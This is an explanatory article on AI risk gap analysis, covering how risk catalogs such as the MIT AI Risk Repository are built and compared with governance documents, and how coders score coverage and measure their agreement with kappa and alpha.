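# Finding neglected AI risks by comparing risk catalogs with what institutions cover

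## What a gap analysis of AI risks compares

A gap analysis of AI risks compares a list of harms that AI might cause with a record of what institutions are doing about them. The analyst counts the laws, tests, grants or other items that address each risk on the list, and reports the risks with low counts as possible gaps. The intended readers are mostly policymakers, funders and researchers, who have more candidate risks than they can investigate individually.

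Every analysis of this kind has three parts. One is the *risk catalog*, a list of risks sorted into categories. Several recent analyses use the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled from 74 earlier frameworks and divided into 24 categories, or *subdomains* (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). Each subdomain has a short definition. Environmental harm, for instance, includes the energy data centers use and the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware.

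The *corpus* is the set of documents, evaluations or grants that the analyst examines as a proxy for institutional activity, which nobody can observe in full. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 U.S. federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The documents include proposals as well as enacted law, and their last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Another analyst could compare the same risk catalog with state laws or company policies and correctly find different gaps.

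The third part is a rule for deciding whether an item covers a risk. A *coder*, who may be a person or a language model, applies the rule to every pair of item and risk. Hung and colleagues used data coded as no coverage, minimal coverage or good coverage. Minimal coverage is a mention of a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. Good coverage requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph. The text must also address the risk itself. For example, a document that sets up an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

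Different scoring rules give different results. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks, counting only what each document mandates. Aspirational language in a preamble earns at most a 1. The average score over all 609 pairings is 0.64. Under the three-level rule, the same preamble could count as a mention, with the same weight in the tally of mentions as a page of binding procedure.

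### A worked example

Two figures summarize each row of the finished grid. *Breadth* is the share of documents in the corpus that mention the risk. *Depth* is the share of those mentioning documents that treat the risk in substance:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all documents in the corpus

depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk

This example uses four risks and five invented documents: a law on government purchases of AI (A), a cybersecurity guideline (B), a bill against voice-cloning scams (C), an executive order (D) and a technical standard for AI agents (E).

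| Risk | A | B | C | D | E | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | brief | good | – | brief | brief | 4/5 = 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Fraud and scams | – | brief | good | good | – | 3/5 = 60% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Environmental harm | good | – | – | brief | – | 2/5 = 40% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Multi-agent risks | – | – | – | – | brief | 1/5 = 20% | 0/1 = 0% |

Attacks on AI systems rank first by breadth but third by depth, because three of the four documents that mention them do so only in passing. Multi-agent risks, which are harms from interactions between AI systems, rank last on both measures.

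Multi-agent risks' last place in the depth ranking depends on one cell. Suppose the technical standard has one sentence warning that agents can trigger each other's errors, followed by a page on identifiers and shut-off procedures for agents that trade with each other. The first coder read the page as being about compatibility and recorded a brief mention. A second coder reads it as a safeguard against the danger in the warning and records good coverage. Both readings are defensible. The second raises the depth of multi-agent risks from 0% to 100% and moves them from last to first in the depth ranking, while their breadth stays at 20%. Without the warning sentence, the cell would be empty, breadth would be zero, and depth would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

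Real corpora are larger, but the rows that interest a gap analyst most often contain nearly as few documents as this one. In the federal corpus, Hung and colleagues report nine documents that mention multi-agent risks, of which one gives good coverage, for a depth of 11.1%. If one more of the nine gave good coverage, depth would rise to 22.2%. Multi-agent risks would then move ahead of three subdomains, including AI system security, whose depth of 22.0% comes from 73 of 332 documents. Upgrading one security document in the same way would raise the security figure by only 0.3 percentage points. Hung and colleagues warn about this sensitivity and put an asterisk on every row with 34 or fewer mentions.

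For a rare risk, breadth is less sensitive than depth to isolated coding errors, because recoding one of the 684 documents changes it by only about 0.15 percentage points. The main evidence that multi-agent risks get little federal attention is therefore that they are mentioned only nine times, and the depth score adds almost nothing. A larger corpus would not fix the errors of a coder who consistently overlooks a risk that goes by unfamiliar names.

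Breadth and depth can also differ where the counts are more reliable. Exposure to toxic content appears in only 38 of the 684 documents, but 17 of those treat it in substance, giving it the highest depth of any subdomain, 44.7%. System security has the greatest breadth, appearing in close to half of the documents, but one of the lower depths. A finding that a risk is "least covered" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst says which measure was used.

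### What the audits count

The documents in the example are mostly laws and policy texts. Audits also count agency mandates, developers' safety frameworks, evaluations and grants, and an empty cell means something different for each kind of coverage.

An empty cell for laws and other government documents means that no text in the archive connects the risk with AI, though a general law may still cover it. For an agency's *mandate* (its legal authority and duty to act on a matter), it means that the analyst found no statute or order that assigns the risk to that agency. For developers' safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out which dangers they will watch for and how they will respond, it means that the company's framework makes no commitment on the risk, though its staff may still work on it. For evaluations, it means that no test in the *evaluation portfolio* (the full set of tests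 that a developer, an institute or a research field runs on AI models) measures the risk, either because nobody has built one or because no test of a model could measure it, as with the concentration of market power. For grants, it means that no award in the funders' records has a description that matches the risk, though the work may still go on under another name or with other funding.

These differences make it risky to add the cells together. The grid in *Most AI governance doesn't govern* has columns for the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so its overall average weights a binding regulation, a statement by governments and a company's own policy equally. Hung and colleagues use only one type of corpus but still acknowledge a milder version of this problem, because a narrow document counts as much as a major executive action. Using a separate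 table for each kind of institution loses less information than combining them.

### Where the method comes from

Large catalogs made the method practical for AI. Earlier lists were too incomplete to measure coverage against, since the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues compared covered, on average, 8 of the 24 subdomains. The MIT group released the first version of its repository, with more than 700 risks, in August 2024. At the time, Neil Thompson, who heads the group, described the release as part of a larger effort "to identify if there are gaps in our current approaches," according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*.

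The first large comparison followed in October 2025, when Mylius, Slattery and colleagues matched more than 950 governance documents to the catalog in a pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The live version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, now holds over 1,000 documents, most from the United States. It carries a notice that its patterns are only "indicative" until further analysis validates them.

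Conservation planners had been doing something similar since the 1980s. In *Gap Analysis*, Scott, LaRoe and Jennings describe a U.S. program that maps vegetation and the ranges of vertebrate species and compares the maps with existing conservation areas. The gaps are the species and habitats that those areas don't adequately represent. Planners also distinguish a reserve that only touches a species' range from one that could keep the species alive. *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* applies both tests to threatened vertebrates. A species meets the "representation" target if any part of its range overlaps a protected area. The "adequacy" target requires protecting the whole range of a species confined to less than 1,000 square kilometers, but only 10% of a range larger than 250,000 square kilometers. Breadth in an AI gap analysis resembles the representation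 target. Hung and colleagues offer no counterpart to the adequacy target, and they caution that their composite scores rank sectors against one another but don't estimate the size of any gap.

A second related method, the evidence gap map, comes from research synthesis. Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence Gap Maps*, describe a grid with policy interventions as rows and outcomes as columns. Each cell holds the studies that measured that intervention's effect on that outcome, and an empty cell suggests where to commission research. They do not intend the maps to yield policy recommendations by themselves. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, date the earliest evidence maps to 2003 and add that people who commission them often fail to understand that a map commonly shows what evidence exists but not the findings. A count of AI governance documents is easy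 to misread in the same way, since it shows where text exists but not whether the text protects anyone.

### From low coverage to neglect

A risk is *neglected* if it gets less attention than it warrants, given its severity, its likelihood and what can be done about it. Gap analysis is appealing because it infers neglect from how few items mention a risk, but that inference takes several steps. One row of the federal corpus illustrates them. Of the 684 documents, 38 mention environmental harm from AI and 2 discuss it substantively.

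The coding must be accurate enough that a second coder using the same definition would find roughly the same 38. The corpus must also contain the relevant activity. AGORA typically leaves out generally applicable law, but a statute that limits power plant emissions applies to a plant supplying a data center even if the statute never mentions AI. The federal corpus also excludes state rules and private standards.

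A gap analysis also depends on documents reflecting what institutions do. A bill that never passed can add to the breadth of coverage without changing anyone's behavior, and an agency can act on a problem without publishing an AI document about it.

Even if all of this holds, the analyst has shown only that environmental harm receives little attention. Whether it receives too little depends on how bad the harm is, how likely it is and whether further effort would help. As Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the catalog does not record likelihood or severity, so the analyst has to use other sources to make that judgment.

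Hung and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk. Finance and insurance received the top median rating in 17 of the 24 subdomains, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad risk domain mention the sector. This gap looks like neglect, but it could also reflect the limits of the archive, which excludes most of the general regulation that applies heavily to finance. Hung and colleagues conclude only that finance deserves a closer look, and say that low coverage need not mean inadequate governance.

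*Most AI governance doesn't govern* finds that 11 of its 29 risks score near zero across all 21 instruments, and it concludes that the emptiest categories offer "the highest marginal return on new governance investment." The post does argue that these risks are serious, but its scores do not measure severity or what new rules would cost or achieve. The conclusion could be true, but it needs evidence beyond these scores.

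Frequent mention of a risk doesn't necessarily mean good protection against it, either. More documents in the federal corpus mention AI system security than any other subdomain, but 259 of those 332 documents give it only a few sentences and no specific measures.

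## Choosing the list of risks, and what the list leaves out

A gap analysis can find gaps only among the categories in its risk catalog, so the choice of catalog partly determines the result. The MIT AI Risk Repository deserves the closest look because several audits rely on it and its methods are published in detail, including the steps where risks could drop out.

### Building the MIT catalog

Slattery and colleagues began in April 2024 by searching seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic publications. They looked for English-language documents that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy," and the word "risk," "harm" or "hazard." The search, citation tracing and a first round of expert suggestions produced 17,288 unique records.

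The team screened 7,945 of these records and left the other 9,343 unread. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts in ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped when, among other conditions, 50 records in a row were irrelevant. Researchers often use this procedure in large reviews, but it can miss relevant papers. The team had picked out four key papers that a good search should find, and the first model ranked one of them several thousand places down. The team blamed a bug and switched to a second model, which put that paper among its first two suggestions.

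The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. People have since recommended another 122, of which 31 met the criteria, bringing the total to 74. Of those 74, 40 came from recommendations, 21 from the database search, and the rest from citation tracing. The catalog therefore depends heavily on who knows about the project and sends it material.

Team members then copied each risk as its source presented it, which gave 1,725 entries. The number of distinct dangers is smaller, because a heading such as "Privacy risks" and an item under it about leaking sensitive information count as separate entries, and the same danger can appear in dozens of other frameworks.

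The team sorted the entries using "best fit" framework synthesis, which means coding entries against an existing taxonomy and revising it to accommodate whatever doesn't fit. They started with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. One author coded 100 entries against it. The entries that didn't fit were most often about failures of AI systems and weaknesses in their security, so the team added a seventh domain and several new subcategories. The same author coded another 100 entries and then the remaining 577, with revisions after each round. This produced 23 subdomains (the 24th came later) in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

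### How the building rules affect an audit

The team wanted broad classifications, so it left out documents that cover only one category of risk, one sector or one location. This mainly affects new risks, because researchers often first describe a danger in a paper on that danger alone, and it enters the catalog only after somebody puts it on a longer list. The exclusion of single-sector documents matters to anyone who audits a specialized regulator. Slattery and colleagues suggest that users in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a taxonomy made for that field.

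The team also left out non-English documents because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. An auditor of Japanese policy could find all 24 subdomains well covered and still miss a risk that only Japanese authors discuss.

Broad rows can also hide gaps. One subdomain covers "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm," which puts malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons together. A bill about malware counts as coverage of the whole row even if no law in the corpus mentions biological weapons. An early draft of the taxonomy had a separate row for lethal autonomous weapons, but the next draft dropped it, and the published description treats such weapons mostly as part of this broader subdomain. An analyst using the final version would therefore have to split the row to report a gap in the rules on autonomous weapons.

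Sorting risks into rows also takes judgment. Slattery and colleagues put each entry in its single most relevant subdomain, although some entries could fit in more than one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use. Usually one reviewer decided and took difficult cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can reliably sort new risks with the taxonomy. Two audits that use the same catalog could therefore disagree because their coders sort risks differently.

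The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) in the taxonomy. The other 219 lacked the necessary detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. Leaving most of them out probably does no harm, but a concern may be vague because it is new.

The catalog doesn't rate severity or likelihood, so it is also little help in judging which rows matter most. According to Kobie's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the project planned at launch to have outside experts rank the risks, but the version published in 2026 still lists such ratings as future work. Frequency is a poor substitute because it measures how often people writing broad frameworks have thought of a risk, and most of those frameworks focus on language models. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the frameworks, multi-agent risks in 7% and the welfare of AI systems in 3%, which is two documents.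 The number of entries is no better as a guide, since a single long report that divides its topic finely can fill a row. Multi-agent risks account for 3% of all entries and competition between AI developers or states for only 1%, though three times as many documents discuss competition as discuss multi-agent risks.

### Catalogs from other sources

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes AIR 2024, a risk taxonomy extracted by hand from 8 government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Its lowest level has 314 categories, which are far more specific than the MIT subdomains. For example, it divides hate speech into separate categories by target, such as age, gender and occupation.

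*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's risk catalog for organizations that deploy AI. The catalog combines earlier research, real examples and expert opinion. It sorts risks by whether they originate in a system's inputs, its inference, its outputs, or outside the technology. A company can go through the list, decide which risks apply to a planned product, and record why the others don't.

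The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, starts from the legal concept of "systemic risk." Its safety and security chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also look for other systemic risks. A short list makes sense when every item requires an expensive assessment, but it would be a poor inventory of everything that could go wrong.

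| Catalog | Where its risks come from | Structure | MIT subdomains covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 74 papers and reports | 24 subdomains in 7 domains | 24 |
| AIR 2024 | 8 regulations, 16 company policies | 314 categories in four levels | 11 |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Research, real examples, experts | Four groups, by origin of the risk | 16 |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Act's concept of systemic risk | Four named risks and a duty to look for others | Not coded |

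The last column comes from Slattery and colleagues, who coded each of their source frameworks against their own subdomains. Their tables identify frameworks only by author and year, so the matches to AIR 2024 and IBM's Risk Atlas are likely but not certain. The missing subdomains are more informative than the totals. In their coding, AIR 2024 has nothing in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, and nothing on environmental harm or the concentration of power. The Risk Atlas covers reliability and transparency but leaves out cyberattacks and weapons, the concentration of power, races between developers, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

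IBM's omissions are reasonable for a company that wants to deploy a chatbot responsibly, since such a company can do little about an arms race. But the list would serve a national government badly because it leaves out several problems that only governments can address. AIR 2024 is the better choice for checking whether developers' tests keep up with existing rules. Finding what those rules overlook requires a catalog that wasn't derived from them.

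### When the list comes from the laws

Checking laws against a catalog made from laws is circular. Suppose an analyst codes the 24 documents behind AIR 2024 against its 314 categories. Each category came from at least one of those documents, so with consistent coding no row can be empty, and the lowest possible breadth (the share of documents that cover a category) is 1/24, or about 4%. A danger that all 24 documents ignore has no row, so the analyst could find which documents omit risks that others cover, but not which risks they all miss.

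The circularity is weaker when the corpus differs from the source documents. If the analyst coded only the eight regulations, a category that came solely from company policies could turn out empty. That would be a real finding, because companies would be restricting something these regulations don't mention.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the catalog to a different kind of material. They compared three benchmarks, standard sets of test prompts for AI models, with the 45 categories on the taxonomy's third level. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None of the benchmarks covered automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although regulatory documents in the EU, the United States and China all address it. This is good evidence that the three benchmarks lagged behind the written rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules are complete.

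The MIT catalog is less exposed to circularity in an audit of laws, because 59 of its 74 sources are academic papers or preprints. But its sources also include frameworks from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology and the British government, and if one of these is also in the corpus, it counts on both sides of the comparison. Circularity is more of a problem in an audit of research, because a topic that researchers have ignored entirely is unlikely to appear in a catalog made mostly from academic papers.

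### Risks that have no row

A risk that no document covers appears as an empty row in the results only if it is on the list. Coders compare documents only with the definitions they are given, so better coding cannot reveal a risk that the list omits.

For example, none of the 23 subdomains in the August 2024 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository was for multi-agent risks. That December, the project promised quarterly updates during 2025, with new frameworks and changed risk definitions (*Repository Updates*, 2024). A later update added 22 frameworks, brought the database to 1,612 entries and introduced a multi-agent subdomain, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. Slattery and colleagues date the 22 additions to the period up to March 2025, and the repository lists a report update for April, so the subdomain was probably added that spring.

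The taxonomy had no category for multi-agent risks in January 2025, so an auditor who used it then could not have reported them as a gap. The coder would have put a bill's chapter on colluding trading agents under another heading or nowhere, and the results would have looked the same as if no bill had mentioned the subject. The federal audit described in the previous section could count nine documents on these risks only because the catalog had since added a category for them.

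The change also depended on a lucky exception to the rule against documents that cover only one risk. The catalog's description of the new subdomain relies almost entirely on one 2025 report about multi-agent risks, and Slattery and colleagues placed all of that report's entries there. A strict reading of the rule would have excluded the report. But before the subdomain existed, a reader could have counted conflict, collusion and failed coordination between AI systems as several different risks, because whether a document covers "one category" depends on the categories already in use.

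All five frameworks that discuss multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025, so the catalog caught up with these risks quickly. But AI welfare has received little attention even though one framework mentioned it in 2016, and only one other has mentioned it in the nearly ten years since. Slattery and colleagues expect new categories to emerge where existing ones meet, for example when advanced language models control robots.

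Gaps in a risk catalog are harder to notice when several datasets share it. The MIT AI Risk Repository now has a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that connects risks, incidents, governance documents and mitigations through one structure, so an analyst can follow a single subdomain through all four datasets. But if the structure lacks a category, every dataset lacks it, and the agreement between them is not independent evidence that the list is complete.

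### Ways to catch missing risks

The easiest remedy is an "other" code for passages that describe a risk from AI but fit no row. The MIT team used the same idea when it built its taxonomy, and the leftovers from its first 100 entries led to a new domain. In a gap analysis, though, the code can't catch a risk that no document in the corpus mentions, which is the kind the analyst most wants to find. Passages coded "other" can show that the catalog is out of date, but the catalog may be incomplete even if there are none.

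Incident reports let the analyst check the catalog against evidence from outside the documents. The analyst takes a sample of reported harms, tries to place each one in the catalog, and looks at those that don't fit. Published tests of this check are scarce. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It applies the MIT subdomains to 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. A language model rewrote each case as a neutral description of a planned use, as though the harm had not happened yet. A second system then searched the web for evidence that a given subdomain was a risk for that use.

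The system confirmed the risk in 196 of the 200 cases. It also confirmed a risk in 33 of 120 invented pairs that were supposed to have none, so part of its success comes from a tendency to confirm risks even when there are none. The results suggest that the subdomains are usable for real incidents, but they don't show that the subdomains are complete, because each incident came with a matching subdomain. To test completeness, researchers would have to give coders unlabeled incidents and count how many fit no subdomain.

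One of the four misses involved Zillow, the property company, which closed its Offers division after inaccurate price predictions. The system found papers about highly accurate house-price models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk, even though the failure had already occurred.

Incident reports also cover only harms that have happened and that somebody has reported, and better software won't change that. Tirupathi and colleagues point out that a risk with no incidents and no literature may be the most important one to flag. But their system would reject such a risk, because it treats a lack of evidence the same as evidence against the risk.

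To find risks that lie further ahead, an auditor can use horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of new problems, usually with experts' help. The MIT project does something similar when it asks for recommendations, but it accepts only published frameworks. An auditor can instead ask specialists, before coding starts, which risks the list lacks, and add their answers as provisional rows. Bagehorn and colleagues explain that IBM's software for the Risk Atlas supports this by letting users define their own risks and map them to existing catalogs. However, the new rows depend on whom the auditor asks, and experts who read the same papers are likely to overlook the same risks. There is also no obvious point at which to stop searching.

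Analysts should record which version of the catalog they used and keep a copy of the file so that later analysts can check it. The year alone isn't precise enough. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories in December 2025, yet the total rose by only 113, from 1,612 entries in the earlier update to 1,725 in the published paper. The team may have merged or removed entries, or used a looser count in the announcement.

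Version records also prevent a mistake in comparisons over time. If a 2024 audit has no documents under multi-agent risks and a 2026 audit has nine, the increase could come entirely from adding a row for those risks to the list between the two audits. The only way to find out is to code the older documents again with the newer list.

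## Coding documents by hand and measuring whether coders agree

After choosing a list of risks, the analyst needs someone to read each document and decide which risks it addresses. Careful readers often disagree, so a low count for a risk may partly reflect who did the reading. Social scientists have a standard procedure for limiting the disagreement and measuring what remains.

### From the unit to the final code

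The analyst first chooses a unit, which can be a whole document, a section or a single provision. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) say they code most laws as one item but split up large laws with scattered AI provisions, such as the annual U.S. National Defense Authorization Act. This choice affects breadth. If a law has ten sections on AI and one of them mentions multi-agent risks, the law adds one mention to the calculation either way, but it counts as one document when coded whole and ten when coded by section.

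In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) used single provisions as their unit of analysis to find out how many of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems address a danger specific to AI, and how many only require a process or paperwork. They divided Articles 8 to 15 into the smallest numbered parts and split these again wherever another "shall," "must" or "may" introduced a separate statement. This produced 111 candidates. They dropped 24 that put no duty of their own on companies, such as permissions and powers of the European Commission, which left 87 requirements. Another team could follow the same rules and get the same 87. However, such small units can separate a warning from a safeguard that appears several sections later.

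The analyst then writes a codebook, the coders' instructions for each category. The AGORA codebook gives most categories a definition and adds sample text and keywords for the more complex ones. It also tells coders to consider only a law's operative text and to count only what the law states or directly implies. Boundary cases are often the most useful part. The first section's worked example included a disputed technical standard for AI agents, and a codebook entry like this one would have settled the dispute:

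| Passage in the document | Code for multi-agent risks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that agents can trigger each other's errors, then shut-off procedures | Good | Names the danger and sets procedures |
| The same warning alone | Minimal | Names the danger without any measures |
| A page on message formats for agents | None | Compatibility is not a danger |
| A rule against an agent leaking customer data | None | Involves one agent, so it belongs under privacy |

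Next, the coders practice on a small sample, compare answers and revise the codebook. Schnitzer and colleagues had four raters code 21 of the 87 requirements and repeat the exercise until their agreement passed a set threshold. The raters then coded all 87, including the 21 they had already discussed, so the agreement reported for the full set is probably a little too high. Measuring agreement only on requirements the raters had not discussed would have avoided this problem.

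At least two people should then code the same items without seeing each other's answers. For AGORA, one annotator codes a document, and a second reviews it and discusses disagreements with the first. This catches mistakes, but it can't show how often people coding independently would agree, because the reviewer starts from the first person's answers. To test that, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators and reviewers.

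The rule for settling disputes also affects the results. Schnitzer and colleagues weighted each vote by the rater's confidence (0.33 for low, 0.66 for medium and 1.00 for high), so one rater with high confidence outvotes three with low confidence, whose votes add up to 0.99. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI risks insurers cover, used three human coders who discussed their disagreements. If a cell remained contested, they chose the more conservative code, for example by changing "affirmative" coverage to "silent." In a gap analysis, breaking ties toward less coverage creates gaps, though the same caution is sensible for somebody buying insurance. The analyst should keep the original codes and show whether the main findings hold when every dispute is settled the other way.

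### The three-point rubric

The MIT governance mapping, which supplied the data for the federal audit by Hung and colleagues, scores coverage as 1 (none), 2 (minimal) or 3 (good), using the rubric described in the first section. The rubric combines length with content, so some passages fit neither a 2 nor a 3. For example, three pages on AI fraud that propose no measures are too long for a 2 but don't qualify for a 3. A one-sentence ban on cloned voices in sales calls, which contains a measure but no procedure, also fits neither score. A codebook should specify which criterion takes priority. For a gap analysis, it should probably be the measures, since describing a danger at length doesn't protect anyone from it.

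The rubric's rule that a text must address the risk itself can exclude a great deal. For example, Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets 18 requirements for a risk management system, and Schnitzer and colleagues' raters classified all of them as process requirements. The article requires companies to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but leaves them to work out which features of AI cause those risks. Under the MIT rule, such a text would get no credit for most subdomains, even if it led companies to deal with many of those risks. Dropping the rule would be worse, because almost any law with an oversight procedure would then count as covering almost every risk.

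Coders find the rule hardest to apply to "governance failure," because the risk sounds like the documents' usual subject. An early version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model doing the coding misapplied this category so badly that the category's high count could not be used.

Mylius and colleagues cut the project's scale from five levels to three in their April 2026 update because the shorter scale was more reliable, according to a summary in the newsletter *Learn By Doing With Steven*. That is plausible, since coders have fewer neighboring levels to confuse. But the team also changed the model's instructions to reduce overconfidence, so the scale may not be the only cause of any improvement. The shorter scale loses detail, because a law with one adequate procedure and a law with an entire enforcement regime both get a 3.

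### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two coders give the same code. When few documents mention a risk, raw agreement can be high even if neither coder has read the documents, because two people who mark nearly every document "absent" will agree on most of them.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

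kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned codes at random, at the same rates as in the actual coding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders check 100 documents for a rare risk. Both mark it present in 1 document and absent in 94. They disagree on the other 5, of which coder A marks 3 as present and coder B marks the other 2.

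| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A: absent | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 95%. By chance, both coders would mark a document present with probability 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012 and absent with probability 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9312, so expected agreement is 0.9324. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26, because the coders agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

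*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn at random from the pooled 200 (7 "present" and 193 "absent") would differ, which is 2 × 7 × 193 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.068. Observed disagreement is 0.05, so alpha is also about 0.26. Alpha suits the three-point rubric better than plain kappa because it can count a disagreement between "none" and "good" as worse than one between "none" and "minimal." It also allows for more than two coders and for missing codes.

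### Why rare risks are the least reliable

Suppose the coders still disagree on 5 documents, split 3 to 2, but both find the risk in 45 and neither finds it in 50. Raw agreement is still 95%, but kappa is now 0.90. Kappa is higher than when both coders found the risk in only one document, because the 5 disagreements are now few compared with the documents they both marked.

Some researchers treat this drop as a defect of kappa. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that classifies AI incidents by how, if at all, someone stopped the system, cautions that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, and recommends reading it together with raw agreement. Reading both helps in judging how well the coders classified the documents overall, but a gap analyst cares mostly about the rare category. In the first example, the coders marked 6 documents between them but agreed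 on only 1, so the final count could be anywhere from 1 to 6 depending on how they settle their disputes. The 95% mostly reflects easy decisions about documents that don't mention the risk. Reporting the 6 and the 1 would be more informative than either statistic alone.

Coders see few examples of a rare risk in training, so they may meet the first hard case only after the codebook is final. A random practice sample of 21 of the 684 federal documents would have about a 75% chance of containing none of the nine that mention multi-agent risks. Perfect agreement on such a sample would be no evidence that coders agree about multi-agent risks. The analyst can add documents that match likely keywords, along with some random ones in case a document describes the risk in other words. But kappa depends on how common the risk is, so the figure from this enriched sample doesn't apply directly to the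 whole corpus.

### Published agreement figures

Arnold and colleagues measured coder agreement for all 77 AGORA categories on their 21 documents. They report averages of 91.4 for Guilford's g and 0.83 for Gwet's AC1, two alternatives to kappa that fall much less when a category is rare. In the rare-risk example above, where kappa is 0.26, g would be 0.90 and AC1 about 0.95.

The published labels for these agreement figures may be wrong. For a yes-or-no category, g is twice the raw agreement minus one. If the raw agreement is 91.4%, g is .83, which is the figure printed for AC1. The lowest values fit the same pattern, since 71.4% gives .43, which is also printed as AC1. So the pairs probably agreed on 91.4% of decisions, with a g of .83. Either way, AGORA's coding looks fairly consistent on average, but the figures are weak evidence about its rarest categories.

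Schnitzer and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, separately for each category. Agreement was 0.73 on requirements for documents, 0.66 on requirements for processes and 0.61 on requirements that address AI risks. Two of the four raters reached only 0.46 on AI risks, the category the study was about. At least one rater classified 44 of the 87 requirements as addressing AI risks, but only 27 kept that classification after the vote. The headline finding that 31% of the requirements address AI risks directly therefore depends heavily on how the team combined the votes.

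The coders in *The Law of Stop* also agreed less often as the questions demanded more judgment. They gave the same answer for 91% of incidents on the initial screen, 80% on the mechanism that stopped the system and 60% on feasibility. A gap analysis that reports one average across all its questions would hide these differences.

### When coders agree and are both wrong

Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, where all four raters worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI engineering and research. Benoit's teaching slides on content analysis, *Day 3*, distinguish three tests. Having a coder recode the same text later checks stability, comparing independent coders checks whether others can reproduce the results, and comparing the codes with a trusted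 standard checks accuracy.

The Comparative Manifesto Project codes party manifestos to estimate where parties stand on policy, and many researchers use its data. But nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by one coder. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) tested accuracy by giving trained coders sample texts and comparing their codes with the project's "gold standard" codes. They estimated how often coders confused each category with the others and traced how these errors affected the project's widely used left-right scale. They called the misclassification "serious and systemic" and recommended a much simpler coding scheme.

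The same error rates would distort the counts for rare and common AI risks differently. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a coder finds 80% of the documents that mention a risk and wrongly marks 1% of those that don't. If this coder marks 9 of 684 documents for multi-agent risks, roughly 7 of the marks are false, and the best estimate of the true number is about 3. If the same coder marks 332 documents for AI system security, the best estimate is about 412. The count for the rare risk is then about three times the true number and the count for the common one is about a fifth too low, so the real gap between them is larger than the counted gap. But if a coder made no false marks and missed half of the documents that mention multi-agent risks, a count of 9 would mean the true number was 18, so an analyst who hasn't tested the coder's accuracy doesn't know whether to correct the count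 up or down.

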